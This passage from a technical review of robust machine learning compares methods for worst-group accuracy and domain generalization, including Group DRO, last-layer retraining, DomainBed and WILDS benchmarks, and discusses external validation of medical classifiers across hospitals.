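| Groups balanced, discarding | Yes | 89.1% | 85.6% | 68.9% | 71.8% | 78.8% |
| Groups balanced, reweighting | Yes | 87.6% | 84.3% | 69.6% | 72.0% | 78.4% |
| Group DRO | Yes | 87.1% | 86.9% | 78.0% | 69.9% | 80.5% |

Group DRO has the highest mean, but nearly all of its lead over simple balancing comes from MultiNLI. On the other three datasets, the differences are within the variation between runs. Discarding data made training about seven times as fast as with Group DRO.

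Ordinary training, in the first row, reached 85.5% on Waterbirds, where Sagawa and colleagues had reported 60.0% with standard settings. Idrissi and colleagues tried 50 combinations of settings for each method and kept the network with the best worst-group accuracy at any point in training. They measured that accuracy on a validation set, a separate sample used to choose between models. This requires group labels on the validation set, even when training uses none. When they chose by average accuracy instead, the mean in the last column fell by 15.6 points for ordinary training and 14.9 for Group DRO. The way a developer chooses a model can therefore matter more than the training method.

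A developer without group labels can still choose well among models. Yang and colleagues picked models by their accuracy on the worst class, such as "blond", instead of the worst group. Averaged over six datasets, the worst-group accuracy of these models was 1.8 points below that of the best possible choice, compared with 15.0 points below when models were picked by overall accuracy.

### Learning from the first model's mistakes

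*Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) uses an ordinary network's errors in place of group labels. The method first trains a network for a limited time and lists the training examples it gets wrong. It then trains a second network on a dataset in which each listed example appears many times. The first network learns the background before it learns the bird, so waterbirds on land should be common on the list. The first network's training has to be short because a network that fitted every training example would leave the list empty.

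This method needs no group labels in training, but Liu and colleagues used a labelled validation set to choose the length of the first stage and the number of repeats. Across the four datasets, the method raised worst-group accuracy by 16.2 points over ordinary training and lowered average accuracy by 4.2 points. It closed 75% of the gap in worst-group accuracy between ordinary training and Group DRO.

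Most of that advantage disappeared in the comparison by Idrissi and colleagues, which gave both methods the same number of trials and the same labelled validation set. Just Train Twice averaged 74.1% and ordinary training 73.5%. The two results are compatible if much of the original gain came from tuning, which can also help ordinary training.

### Retraining only the last layer

A neural network's last layer combines the features computed by the earlier layers into a decision. An ordinary network may compute good features for both the bird and the background, but rely too heavily on the background in the last layer. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) trains a network in the ordinary way, freezes the earlier layers, and fits a new last layer to a held-out set in which every group is the same size. Only the held-out set needs group labels.

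Other versions need fewer group labels. One balances the classes in the held-out set instead of the groups. Another, automatic feature reweighting, gives each held-out example a weight proportional to exp(−γp), where p is the probability that the first network gave to the correct label. With γ = 5, an example with p = 0.1 counts 55 times as much as one with p = 0.9. Qiao and colleagues use a small set with group labels to weight each example without one, based on its estimated effect on the worst group's loss. In their tests, this raised worst-group accuracy by an average of one point over the best earlier method with the same number of group labels.

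Reweighting is more effective when only the last layer is trained than when the whole network is. The last layer has relatively few parameters, and with a penalty on their size it cannot fit every example perfectly, so the weights given to the examples affect the result.

Some researchers had reported gains even when the held-out set was as unbalanced as the training set, which was hard to explain. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, first suspected neural collapse, in which long training pulls the features of all examples in a class towards a single point. The largest groups would determine that point, and fresh examples might counteract their influence. But they saw no strong evidence of collapse on any of the four datasets, even after more than three times the usual amount of training.

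They then varied the size of the small groups from 5% to 100% of the size of the large ones, separately for the first stage and the retraining. Retraining gave clear gains only when the held-out set was better balanced than the training set. At a given balance, it reached about the same worst-group accuracy as training the whole network on data with that balance. On Waterbirds and CivilComments, the correlation between the two accuracies was above 0.9.

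This explains the earlier reports. On Waterbirds, for example, researchers had retrained on half of the standard validation set, which is better balanced than the training set. Automatic feature reweighting balances the groups indirectly, by giving more weight to the examples on which the first network did poorly.

### How much average accuracy the methods give up

*Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (Jo, Kim and Chae, 2025) lists average and worst-group accuracy for all of these approaches. The average weights each group by its share of the training data.

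| Method | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, average | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 97.3% | 62.6% | 94.9% | 47.7% |
| Just Train Twice | 89.3% | 83.8% | 88.1% | 81.5% |
| Group DRO | 92.7% | 90.6% | 92.6% | 89.3% |
| Last-layer retraining | 97.0% | 90.2% | 90.6% | 80.7% |

On Waterbirds, last-layer retraining raised worst-group accuracy by 27.6 points and lowered average accuracy by 0.3, while Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy by about as much but lowered the average by 4.6 points. On CelebA, Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy more than last-layer retraining did and lowered the average less. The loss in average accuracy therefore depends on the training method as well as the data.

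The cost also depends on who the classifier will serve. Blond men make up 0.9% of the CelebA training images. If they made up more than about 6%, with the other groups in the same proportions, the figures in the table imply that Group DRO would have the higher average accuracy too. (This assumes that blond men are the worst group for both methods.)

The trade-off between worst-group and average accuracy can be larger on medical images. CheXpert is a set of chest X-rays on which the classifier has to detect any disease. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, by Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026), reports worst-group accuracy rising from 41.7% with ordinary training to 75.8% with last-layer retraining, while average accuracy fell from 88.6% to 79.1%.

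Worst-group accuracy can also conflict with other measures. Yang and colleagues trained over 10,000 models and found that those with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower worst-case precision, meaning that a larger share of the cases they flagged were false alarms.

| Classifier | Ill patients flagged | Healthy patients flagged | Worst-group accuracy | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
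| Cautious | 60 of 100 | 18 of 900 | 60% | 77% |
| Eager | 85 of 100 | 135 of 900 | 85% | 39% |

The eager classifier has much higher worst-group accuracy, but most of the patients it flags are healthy. That may be acceptable if flagged patients only get a second scan, but it is harder to justify if they get surgery.

### What a short list of groups leaves out

These experiments use four to sixteen groups, so they can't test the guarantees for large families, such as the 59,049 groups in the first section. Only the sixteen-group version of CivilComments has overlapping groups. In the other datasets, no method needs a rule for which group takes priority.

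Worst-group accuracy also depends on how finely the researchers divide the data. A group's accuracy is a weighted average of the accuracies of its parts, so splitting a group can lower the worst-group accuracy but never raise it. A classifier with 90% accuracy on blond men might have 95% accuracy on those without glasses and 60% on those with glasses.

In Waterbirds, the bird determines the label, so the dataset gives little information about hospitals that label the same scan differently. It also does not test what happens when one group's labels are so noisy that the group dominates minimax training. The researchers knew the spurious feature in advance, and in Waterbirds they created it.

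Results from these datasets do not always carry over to others. Yang and colleagues tested 20 methods on 12 datasets and found consistent gains where the problem was a spurious feature or a rare class. The methods helped little when some attributes were rare, and they did slightly worse than ordinary training when the test data contained attributes missing from training. Rebalancing the last layer raised worst-group accuracy by an average of 8.1 points for spurious features and 11.9 for rare classes, but did not raise it for rare attributes. A new last layer can't use information that the earlier layers never learned to extract. Balancing the data used to learn the features raised accuracy for rare attributes by 1.1 points.

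### When the small group itself changes

The guarantee for new mixtures of groups assumes that the cases within each group stay the same. Jo and colleagues tested what happens when they change. In one version of CelebA, none of the blond men in the training data wore glasses, but all of those in the test data did.

| Method | Worst group, original | Worst group, changed | Average, original | Average, changed |
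|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 89.3% | 59.8% | 92.6% | 92.4% |
| Progressive expansion | 91.0% | 56.3% | 92.0% | 91.6% |
| Last-layer retraining | 80.7% | 50.3% | 90.6% | 90.5% |
| Jo and colleagues' method | 90.4% | 72.1% | 92.7% | 91.3% |

Progressive expansion starts with a balanced subset and adds the remaining data in stages. Its worst-group accuracy was the highest of any method on the original test but fell by almost 35 points on the changed one. Its average accuracy fell by only 0.4 points because blond men are rare, so a developer who monitored just the average would have missed the failure.

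Jo and colleagues' own method lost about 18 points. It uses the Group DRO procedure and, during training, shifts each example's features a short distance in the direction that raises the loss. The permitted distance is proportional to 1/√n_g, so it is largest for the smallest groups.

How much worst-group accuracy falls depends on how the data change between training and testing. In another experiment, the waterbirds on land were all waterfowl in training and all seabirds at test time. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy was 91.7%, compared with 94.1% on the original test after the researchers corrected some mislabelled species.

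### When the list of groups is incomplete

A developer may also leave a group off the list. At the population level, ordinary training finds the lowest average error in its hypothesis class, so any classifier in that class that does better on some groups must do worse on others. If one of those others is not on the list, nothing in the Group DRO objective protects it.

Gourabathina and colleagues prove a version of this. In any population divided into two or more groups, there is at least one group for which the following holds. If that group is omitted, either ordinary training is already optimal for the remaining groups, or some optimal solution for them has a higher loss on the omitted group than ordinary training does. The theorem doesn't identify that group, and omitting a different one may do no harm.

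Experiments on CelebA show how much these methods depend on group labels. Just Train Twice reaches a worst-group accuracy of 81.1% when its settings are chosen using a validation set with group labels. Without those labels, its worst-group accuracy falls to 48.3%, below the 57.6% for ordinary training.

The results were worse on records of heart patients from an international hospital registry, with groups based on age and sex. Ordinary training reached 93.3% accuracy on the worst group. Without group labels, Just Train Twice reached 67.2% and automatic feature reweighting 52.7%. Even when all the groups were available for choosing settings, the two methods reached only 90.2% and 87.6%. A method that raises worst-group accuracy on data with a strong spurious feature can therefore lower it where ordinary training works well.

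Group DRO can help even when it is given only some of the attributes that define the groups. On the CheXpert X-rays, the researchers gave it only the patients' race or only their gender, then measured accuracy on every combination of the two. Worst-group accuracy was about 70% in both cases, compared with 41.7% for ordinary training, though average accuracy fell from 88.6% to 80.9%.

Gourabathina and colleagues also propose a method that needs no group labels. It finds the directions in a network's feature space along which the network's low-confidence errors are concentrated, and corrects the last layer only along those directions. On CelebA, it reached 82.8% accuracy on the worst group and 95.2% on average. The method assumes that the neglected group appears in the data and that its errors follow a simple pattern, so it would not help patients who are each misclassified for a different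 reason.

### Choosing which data to collect

Instead of changing the training method, a developer could collect more examples from the smaller groups. Pan and colleagues found that the groups often don't need to be equal in size, though that is the usual goal. For each of four datasets, they trained networks on 343 mixtures of four groups, and many unbalanced mixtures did as well as the balanced one.

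Their theory models each feature as a normal distribution and measures accuracy averaged equally over the groups. It requires estimates of how easily the network can distinguish the classes and how easily it can distinguish the values of the spurious feature. These estimates are used to compute which change in the mixture would raise accuracy fastest. That change sometimes differs from a direct move towards equal group sizes. In experiments that started from three such mixtures, following the computed direction improved accuracy more than moving directly towards equal sizes, for the same number of examples added or removed.

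The same calculation can guide resampling. On the 9,000 synthetic bird photographs, repeating images until the groups were equal in size left worst-group accuracy at 36.6%. Repeating them to match a mixture derived from the theory raised it to 54.1%, still well below the accuracy reached by discarding images. The method optimises the average over groups, and Pan and colleagues have no general proof that this also improves the worst one. The calculation becomes much harder as the number of groups grows.

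### Hard examples and planted ones

Methods that don't use group labels often treat an example the first network gets wrong as a member of a neglected group. But the example could also be mislabelled, or an attacker could have planted it to teach the classifier a particular mistake (data poisoning).

Panaitescu-Liess, Kaya and colleagues (2025), in *Like Oil and Water*, tested Just Train Twice and a method that groups examples by clustering their features. Both gave extra weight to at least 93% of the smallest real group, as intended, but also to at least 98% of the examples planted by an attacker. In one test on CelebA, the attack succeeded 98% of the time, compared with 0.3% when the researchers gave the planted examples no extra weight.

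Defences against poisoning can cause the opposite problem, because many of them remove training examples that look unusual, including members of small groups. On a subset of CelebA, one defence reduced worst-group accuracy to 41%, compared with 55% when the researchers prevented it from removing members of the smallest group. Average accuracy was 94% in both cases.

Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions about how losses vary, planted examples are very likely to have higher losses than real members of a small group. A developer who selects the examples with the highest losses would therefore select the planted ones first. Combining the two kinds of method did not solve the problem in their experiments, because a defence strict enough to stop the attack also removed the examples that the small group needed. They suggest that a defence might do better with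 a small reference set that is free of planted examples and balanced across groups, but collecting one requires the same group labels that these methods were meant to avoid.

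## Experiments that test on domains left out of training

Good results on known groups do not show how well a classifier will do in a new domain, such as a new hospital. Researchers usually test this with a leave-one-domain-out design. They train on all but one of the domains in a dataset, measure accuracy on the one left out, and repeat this for each domain. PACS, for example, contains paintings, cartoons, photographs and sketches of seven kinds of object, so researchers train four networks and test each on the style left out of its training data.

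Papers usually report the average of these accuracies. The lowest is also informative, but it isn't the worst-domain accuracy of a single classifier, because each accuracy comes from a different network. Most of these datasets have only four to six domains, whereas the example for the earlier theorem on randomly drawn domains required about 200.

### The data used to choose a model

Researchers normally choose between versions of a network on a validation set that resembles the test data, but a domain that is supposed to be unseen can't supply one. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2021), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, compare three ways to choose:

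- Training-domain validation picks the network with the highest accuracy on held-back examples from the training domains. It assumes that the new domain resembles them.
- Leave-one-domain-out validation withholds each training domain in turn, picks the settings with the best average accuracy on the withheld domains, and retrains on all of them. It assumes that old and new domains come from the same random process.
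- Test-domain validation picks the network that does best on labelled examples from the test domain. A developer wouldn't have these, so Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not accept it as a valid way to compare methods.

The choice of validation data can decide which method appears to work. In a dataset of coloured digits, colour usually agrees with the label in two domains and usually disagrees with it in the third. When the third was the test domain and validation used the training domains, ordinary training reached 10.0% accuracy and IRM, which looks for features with a stable relation to the label, reached 10.2%. With test-domain validation, they reached 28.7% and 58.5%. Networks that rely on colour do best in the training domains, so training-domain validation selects them even if IRM has also produced networks that would do better in the test domain.

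### Ordinary training catches up

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed, a testbed with seven image datasets and fourteen methods. They tried 20 random settings for each method and test domain and repeated the whole study three times, which meant training 58,000 models. The table gives average accuracy over all datasets and domains for four of the methods. CORAL penalises differences between domains in the means and covariances of the network's features.

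| Method | Training-domain validation | Leave-one-domain-out validation | Test-domain validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training (ERM) | 66.6% | 63.2% | 68.7% |
| CORAL | 67.5% | 65.0% | 69.2% |
| IRM | 65.4% | 62.0% | 66.9% |
| Group DRO | 64.8% | 62.7% | 67.9% |

The paper concludes that no method beat ERM by more than one point under any of the three rules, although CORAL leads by 1.8 points in the middle column of its results. None of the improvements was statistically significant. Changing the validation data moved ERM's average by up to 5.5 points, more than any method's lead over it.

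Earlier papers had reported larger gains partly because their baselines were weaker. Some used an 18-layer network, and switching to 50 layers raised ERM's average by 3.7 points. On four datasets with published results, the tuned ERM averaged 81.9%, while the best published competing results for each dataset averaged 81.6%.

The averages hide large differences between domains. The next table uses the results by domain, with training-domain validation, for the five datasets that aren't based on handwritten digits. In each dataset, the same domain was hardest for all three methods.

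| Dataset | Hardest domain | ERM, average | ERM, hardest | CORAL, hardest | Group DRO, hardest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | Sketches | 85.5% | 79.3% | 78.8% | 78.3% |
| VLCS | One of four photo collections | 77.5% | 64.3% | 66.1% | 63.4% |
| OfficeHome | Clip art | 66.5% | 52.4% | 54.4% | 52.7% |
| TerraIncognita | One of four wildlife cameras | 46.1% | 35.7% | 39.8% | 36.4% |
| DomainNet | Quick doodles | 40.9% | 12.2% | 13.4% | 9.3% |

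Group DRO trains for the worst of the known domains, but it did no better than ERM on the hardest new domains. Its mean over the five was 48.0%, compared with 48.8% for ERM and 50.5% for CORAL.

### Shifts that occur in practice

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz themselves question whether these datasets are realistic, since someone who wanted to classify cartoons could label a few. The WILDS collection, introduced in the first section, uses domains such as hospitals, wildlife cameras and countries.

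A low score on a new domain can also mean that the domain is hard for any classifier. So where they had enough data, Koh and colleagues trained a second model on a mixture that included the test domains, and tested both models on the same cases. On the satellite images, accuracy in the worst region was 48.6% for the model trained on images from the later years as well and 32.3% for the one trained without them. For tumours in tissue scans, they instead compared accuracy on new scans from the training hospitals (93.2%) with accuracy at a new hospital (70.3%), so part of that gap could come from harder scans at the new hospital.

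They chose datasets with large drops in accuracy and left out others where it barely changed, so these gaps are not typical of all shifts. Shifts can also compound, as in the satellite data, where the difference between regions appeared only when the images also came from later years.

| Task | Measure | ERM | CORAL | IRM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumours, new hospital | Accuracy | 70.3 | 59.5 | 64.2 | 68.4 |
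| Animals, new cameras | F1 score, averaged over species | 31.0 | 32.8 | 15.1 | 23.9 |
| Land use, later years | Accuracy, worst region | 32.3 | 31.7 | 30.0 | 30.8 |
| Product reviews, new users | Accuracy, 10th-percentile user | 53.8 | 52.9 | 52.4 | 53.3 |
| Toxic comments, known groups | Accuracy, worst group | 56.0 | 65.6 | 66.3 | 70.0 |

ERM scored best on eight of the ten datasets. The clear exception was the comments dataset, the only one where every test group also appears in training. CORAL and IRM gained there because the researchers' implementation sampled the rarer groups more often.

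WILDS and DomainBed report different results on which domains to use for validation. WILDS chose models on a separate set of new domains, such as a further set of cameras, and found this as good as or better than using the training domains. In DomainBed, withholding domains for validation gave worse results. One possible reason is that WILDS datasets tend to have many more domains, so a few withheld ones are more representative of the rest.

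### More recent comparisons

In *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) studied models that combine several kinds of input, such as video and sound. They trained 7,402 networks on six datasets and chose among them by training-domain validation. They conclude that specialised methods offer only marginal improvements over ERM.

Their tables are more favourable to the specialised methods than that suggests. MOOSA, which gives the network extra tasks such as predicting one kind of input from another, had a higher average than ERM in all ten comparisons with several training domains, by 1.0 to 8.3 points. The largest gain was in diagnosing motor faults under new operating conditions.

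| Motor faults | Average over four conditions | Hardest condition |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 69.9% | 42.3% |
| MOOSA | 78.2% | 51.1% |
| Trained on the test condition | 99.9% | 99.8% |

MOOSA gained almost nine points on the hardest condition but remained 49 points below a network trained on that condition. The best method also varied between tasks. MBCD had the highest average for recognising kitchen activities from video and sound, but the lowest for motor faults. A developer could not have used the kitchen results to choose a method for a new task.

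For images alone, tuning still explains much of the progress. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (Zhu, Deng and colleagues, 2025) cites Teterwak and colleagues, who found that better-tuned ERM outperformed all recent specialised methods on DomainBed.

Much current work still follows DomainBed's design. *One-Step Generalization Ratio Guided Optimization for Domain Generalization* (2026) uses the same 50-layer network, pretrained on ImageNet's labelled photographs. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) defines a dataset's score as the mean over its test domains, so a method can improve its score while getting worse on the hardest domain.

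### Unseen domains that the model may have seen

Many researchers now start from CLIP, a model that learned to match images with captions from the web. CLIP can classify an image without further training by comparing it with the name of each class. Its training data probably included many sketches, paintings and pieces of clip art, so withholding sketches from later training does not make them new to the model.

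In *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild*, Son, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tried to remove such knowledge. They trained CLIP not to distinguish DomainNet images from random noise, while continuing to train it on ordinary captioned images to preserve its other abilities. As a control, they trained another copy on the captioned images alone. The table lists their results beside DomainBed's, although the test images may not be exactly the same.

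| DomainNet domain | ERM, trained on the other five | CLIP, no further training | CLIP, control | CLIP, after unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 59.6% | 80.5% | 80.7% | 73.3% |
| Clip art | 58.1% | 64.3% | 67.0% | 53.0% |
| Sketches | 49.8% | 57.9% | 57.2% | 45.5% |
| Paintings | 46.7% | 54.4% | 53.9% | 47.0% |
| Infographics | 18.8% | 41.6% | 41.0% | 34.0% |
| Quick doodles | 12.2% | 12.1% | 8.2% | 0.3% |

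Without any training on DomainNet, CLIP beat DomainBed's ERM on five of the six domains, by as much as 23 points. It was no better on doodles, the hardest domain. The benchmark average would still show an 11-point improvement in generalisation.

The unlearning only partly worked. Average accuracy on DomainNet fell by 9 points relative to the control, but the model still recognised about half of the clip art. It also lost 3 points on ImageNet and 4 points on average over 33 other datasets, so some of the loss on DomainNet may come from general damage to the model rather than from unlearning the domains. Son and colleagues found that existing methods of adapting CLIP did significantly worse when they started from this model. This suggests that those methods work partly because of what CLIP had already learned, though a damaged starting point would also make them worse.

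They also tried to measure novelty directly by scoring how far the images and class names in each of the 33 datasets were from those in ImageNet. They then trained CLIP further on ImageNet. Datasets with higher combined scores tended to benefit less, with a correlation of −0.76. The correlation was −0.61 for the class-name score alone and −0.10 for the image score alone, so unfamiliar class names account for much more of the pattern than unfamiliar-looking images. Because both scores measure distance from ImageNet, a dataset can count as novel even if CLIP was originally trained on its images from the web.

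In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* (2024), Teterwak and colleagues instead score each test image by how well the pretrained model already matches it to its label. They use the score to split DomainBed's images into those the model has in effect learned and those it hasn't, and test methods on each part separately. This avoids having to search the training data, but a low score can also result from a wrong label, and most of the images with the very lowest scores were mislabeled.

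### Does accuracy at home predict accuracy elsewhere?

Choosing a model by its accuracy on the training domains makes sense if that accuracy also predicts accuracy on new ones. Miller and colleagues reported in 2021 that it usually does. Across many models and datasets, the two accuracies lay close to a straight line after a nonlinear rescaling of both. If this held everywhere, developers could concentrate on accuracy on the training domains.

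Teney, Lin and colleagues found cases where it does not hold in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2023). They retrained only the last layer of ten networks that Koh and colleagues had trained on the tissue scans. They used ten random starting points for each network and one to ten passes through the data, which gave 1,000 classifiers. They also trained 24,000 with a penalty that pushes classifiers to rely on different features.

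For nearly all of the ten networks, classifiers with higher accuracy at the training hospitals tended to have lower accuracy at the new one, at least beyond a certain point. The pattern was faint among the 1,000 ordinary classifiers and obvious among the more varied ones. It disappeared when Teney and colleagues plotted all ten networks together and kept only the ordinary classifiers with the longest training. Those classifiers all had similar accuracy at the training hospitals, but their accuracy at the new hospital varied widely. Teney and colleagues argue that earlier studies missed the trade-off because they sampled models this way.

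Teney and colleagues found inverse patterns in four of five further datasets, including the bird photographs, where the measure was worst-group accuracy. They also cite later work by Naganuma and colleagues, who tried a wider range of settings than usual and found that the relationship was not always a straight line. These results don't show how common the trade-off is, which Teney and colleagues say is hard to estimate. The trade-off on the tissue scans is also not inherent in the task, because methods that add knowledge about the images have beaten their best results at both the old and the new hospitals.

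Their argument weakens the DomainBed results that rely on training-domain validation. This selection method discards any network that gives up accuracy on the training domains for accuracy elsewhere, so a method that helps in this way will look useless. But DomainBed also reports results with test-domain validation, and there too the best average was only half a point above ERM's. Training-domain validation hid a large gain from IRM on the coloured digits, where the shift is extreme, but there is little sign of similar gains on the other datasets. Theory does not settle the matter either, since Vedantam, Lopez-Paz and Schwab (2021), in *An Empirical Investigation of Domain Generalization with Empirical Risk Minimizers*, found that the standard bound for domain adaptation does not tightly explain how ERM does on new domains.

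### When the rule changes between places

In most image benchmarks, the correct label depends only on the picture, so a sketch of a dog is still labeled a dog. But records about people leave out much of what determines the outcome. In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (2023), Liu, Wang and colleagues introduced the WhyShift benchmark and tested 22 methods on five datasets of census and traffic records, with over 86,000 combinations of method and settings.

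They split each drop in accuracy into a part caused by different inputs and a part caused by a different rule linking inputs to labels. To do this, they compare the model's accuracy in the two places on the kinds of record that are common in both. If the model does worse on these records in the new place, the rule must have changed. In 87% of the 169 pairs of places where accuracy fell by more than eight points, a changed rule accounted for over half of the drop.

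The last column below gives R², the share of the variation in new-place accuracy explained by a straight-line fit on home accuracy.

| Task and shift | Drop in accuracy | Share due to a changed rule | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, younger to older people | 11.2 points | 0% | 0.84 |
| Public health insurance, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 points | 13% | 0.75 |
| Severity of accidents, California to Oregon | 21.6 points | 60% | 0.04 |
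| Public health insurance, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 points | 62% | 0.38 |
| Moving house, Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 points | 82% | 0.37 |
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 points | 89% | 0.19 |
| Taxi journey times, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 points | 100% | 0.51 |

Home accuracy predicted accuracy on the new domain well in the two cases where the inputs changed more than the rule, and much less well in the other five. This helps reconcile Miller and colleagues' findings with those of their critics, since many standard benchmarks contain mainly changes in the inputs. The pattern isn't exact, because the taxi data have the largest share due to a changed rule but a higher R² than the four rows above them. The researchers also created the shift in the first row artificially, by sampling Californians of different ages.

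When the same features predict different labels in different domains, as with the hospitals that label the same scan differently, lowering a classifier's error in one domain can raise it in another. Suppose 80% of people with a certain census record earn over $50,000 in California, but only 30% of those with the same record do in Puerto Rico. Switching the prediction from "yes" to "no" lowers the error for this record from 70% to 30% in Puerto Rico but raises it from 20% to 80% in California. Liu and colleagues raise this trade-off as a possibility but do not measure its size. They found that the ranking of methods changed a good deal from one shift to another, and that methods that train for the worst case had no consistent advantage.

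More information about each person can reduce the conflict. The income rule differed most for college-educated people in jobs such as management and teaching, which suggested that language might matter. When Liu and colleagues added each person's English proficiency to the records, the drop in accuracy from California to Puerto Rico shrank from 10.3 points to 2.1, while accuracy in California hardly changed. The same addition made no significant difference in South Dakota, so a feature that helps with one shift may not help with another.

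A few labels from Puerto Rico also helped. Adding 250 labelled examples improved accuracy more when they came from the part of the population where the rules differed most than when they were chosen at random. Using labelled data from there to choose the settings substantially improved both worst-case training and methods based on decision trees.

### Giving the model information about the domain

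If the right answer depends on the domain, a developer could give the model metadata m about the domain along with each input x, both in training and in use. Zhu and colleagues analyse this approach, which they call domain-informed training. For a domain that consists of one person's judgements of whether sentences are positive, m could be that person's age. For a new hospital, it could be a sample of unlabelled scans.

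They compare the lowest average error achievable with and without m. Let R_pool be the lowest error of a classifier that sees only x, and R_DI the lowest error of one that sees both. Then

R_pool − R_DI ≥ E[γ(x, m) × 1{the two best classifiers disagree}],

where the last factor is 1 when they disagree and 0 otherwise. The margin γ(x, m) is the gap between the probabilities of the most likely and second most likely labels, given x and m. Metadata therefore help most when they change the answer and leave little doubt about the new one.

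In the income example, suppose half the people with this record live in each place. If a classifier isn't given the place, its best prediction is "yes", with an average error of 45%. A classifier given the place predicts "yes" in California and "no" in Puerto Rico, which lowers the average error to 25%. The two classifiers disagree only on the half of cases in Puerto Rico, where the margin is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, so the formula gives the same gain of 20 points.

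If one classifier is best in every domain, metadata cannot lower the error. Zhu and colleagues offer this to explain why ERM is so hard to beat on image benchmarks. The result compares the best possible classifiers, so it explains why knowing a picture's style adds little in principle. It does not explain why networks recognise only 12% of doodles, because a real network has to learn from five other styles.

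The guarantee also covers only the average error over randomly drawn domains, not the error on the worst domain. A model can use metadata about a new hospital only if it can learn from the training hospitals how such metadata relate to the labelling rule.

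## How classifiers in medicine and content moderation vary across groups

Koh and colleagues chose datasets on which accuracy fell sharply, so their results can't show how far accuracy usually falls. Medicine offers broader evidence, because researchers often test a finished classifier on patients from hospitals that supplied no training data. They call this external validation, to distinguish it from internal validation, which uses held-back patients from the original hospitals.

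### From one hospital to another

Most of these studies report the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a random ill patient gets a higher score than a random healthy one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* (Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues, 2025) reviewed six studies of classifiers for CT and MRI scans, with 120 to 1,247 external cases each. The median fall in AUC was about 0.03. It also cites an earlier review of 86 radiology algorithms, in which 81% did worse on external data and nearly a quarter lost at least 0.10.

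The review's largest drop in specificity, the share of healthy patients whom the classifier clears, came from a single study of neck fractures, where it fell from 94% to 70% on older trauma patients. Sensitivity, the share of ill patients flagged, hardly changed. In the three other studies that list specificity, it fell by one point or rose by two to four. The review did not measure causes, but in one of the six studies, adding synthetic lesions to the training scans raised external AUC from 0.836 to 0.933, which suggests that the original data were too few or too uniform.

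The drop was larger for classifiers that recognise standard views in fetal ultrasound. Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov and Günalp (2026), in *Uncertainty-Calibrated Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Fetal Ultrasound Plane Classification*, found that 27 of 78 studies included external tests, in which accuracy fell by a median of 6.4 points. The middle half of the falls lay between 3.1 and 11.8 points.

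Medical models are often not tested on groups outside their original dataset. *Machine learning models for identifying prediabetes* (2026) covers 110 models, and 109 of them had only internal validation. The remaining model scored 0.590 and 0.523 on two external groups, little better than guessing. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction* (2026), a review of sepsis in intensive care, found external validation in 27 of 75 studies and prospective evidence in three.

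The review *Prognostic Prediction Models for Ulcerative Colitis* (2025) reports a higher pooled AUC in external tests (0.87) than in internal ones (0.83). But only two of its 30 studies fully reported both, so the two averages describe largely different models and do not show that any model did better in external tests.

Even a precise average is a poor guide to how well a classifier will perform at the next hospital. *AI-Based Sepsis Prediction in Hospitalized Adults* (2026) pooled 22 studies of models that predict sepsis more than four hours ahead. The average AUC was 0.926 (95% confidence interval 0.897 to 0.948), but the prediction interval, which estimates where the result of a new study would fall, ran from 0.685 to 0.986. Some of that width comes from differences between the models, so the interval overstates how much a single model would vary across hospitals.

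Averages over patients can mislead in the same way. *Real-world testing of an artificial intelligence algorithm* (2024) compared a chest X-ray system with a radiologist in primary care. The system's accuracy was 95%, but its sensitivity was 48% (interval 30% to 66%). Most findings were absent from most images, so a system could achieve high accuracy by rarely reporting any.

### One threshold on five datasets

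A classifier that ranks patients well can still fail if its threshold is wrong. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Development and Validation of a Deep Learning–Based Automated Detection Algorithm*, trained a network to score each chest X-ray from 0 to 1 for the presence of major disease. They set a threshold of 0.16, which caught 95% of diseased cases in internal validation, and applied it unchanged to five new datasets, each with roughly 100 normal and 100 abnormal images.

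| Dataset | AUC | Ill patients flagged | Healthy patients cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (Korea, the training hospital at a later date) | 0.983 | 91.3% | 100% |
| B (Korea) | 0.979 | 97.3% | 88.0% |
| C (Korea) | 0.979 | 100% | 63.3% |
| D (Korea) | 1.000 | 100% | 94.0% |
| E (France) | 0.973 | 97.9% | 56.6% |

Specificity ranged from 0.566 at the French hospitals to 1.000, while the AUC barely changed. The interval for the French figure runs from 0.46 to 0.67, so chance can't explain the difference. If 50 of every 1,000 patients were ill, the system would flag 49 of them at both hospital B and the French hospitals, but it would also flag 114 healthy patients at hospital B and 412 at the French hospitals.

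*Key challenges for delivering clinical impact with artificial intelligence* (Kelly, Karthikesalingam and colleagues, 2019) cites this result as a sign that thresholds may not carry over to new populations. The threshold is mostly the cause here. When it is raised to 0.46 on the French images, the classifier clears 84.8% of healthy patients and still flags 91.8% of ill ones.

Specificity also varied within the training hospital. At the same threshold, the classifier correctly identified 75% of healthy patients there in internal validation and 100% in the later dataset. The researchers confirmed the later normal images with CT scans, but had picked the earlier ones from radiology reports and checked them by eye. How a team selects its healthy cases may therefore affect specificity as much as a change of hospital does.

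### Fairness at a second hospital

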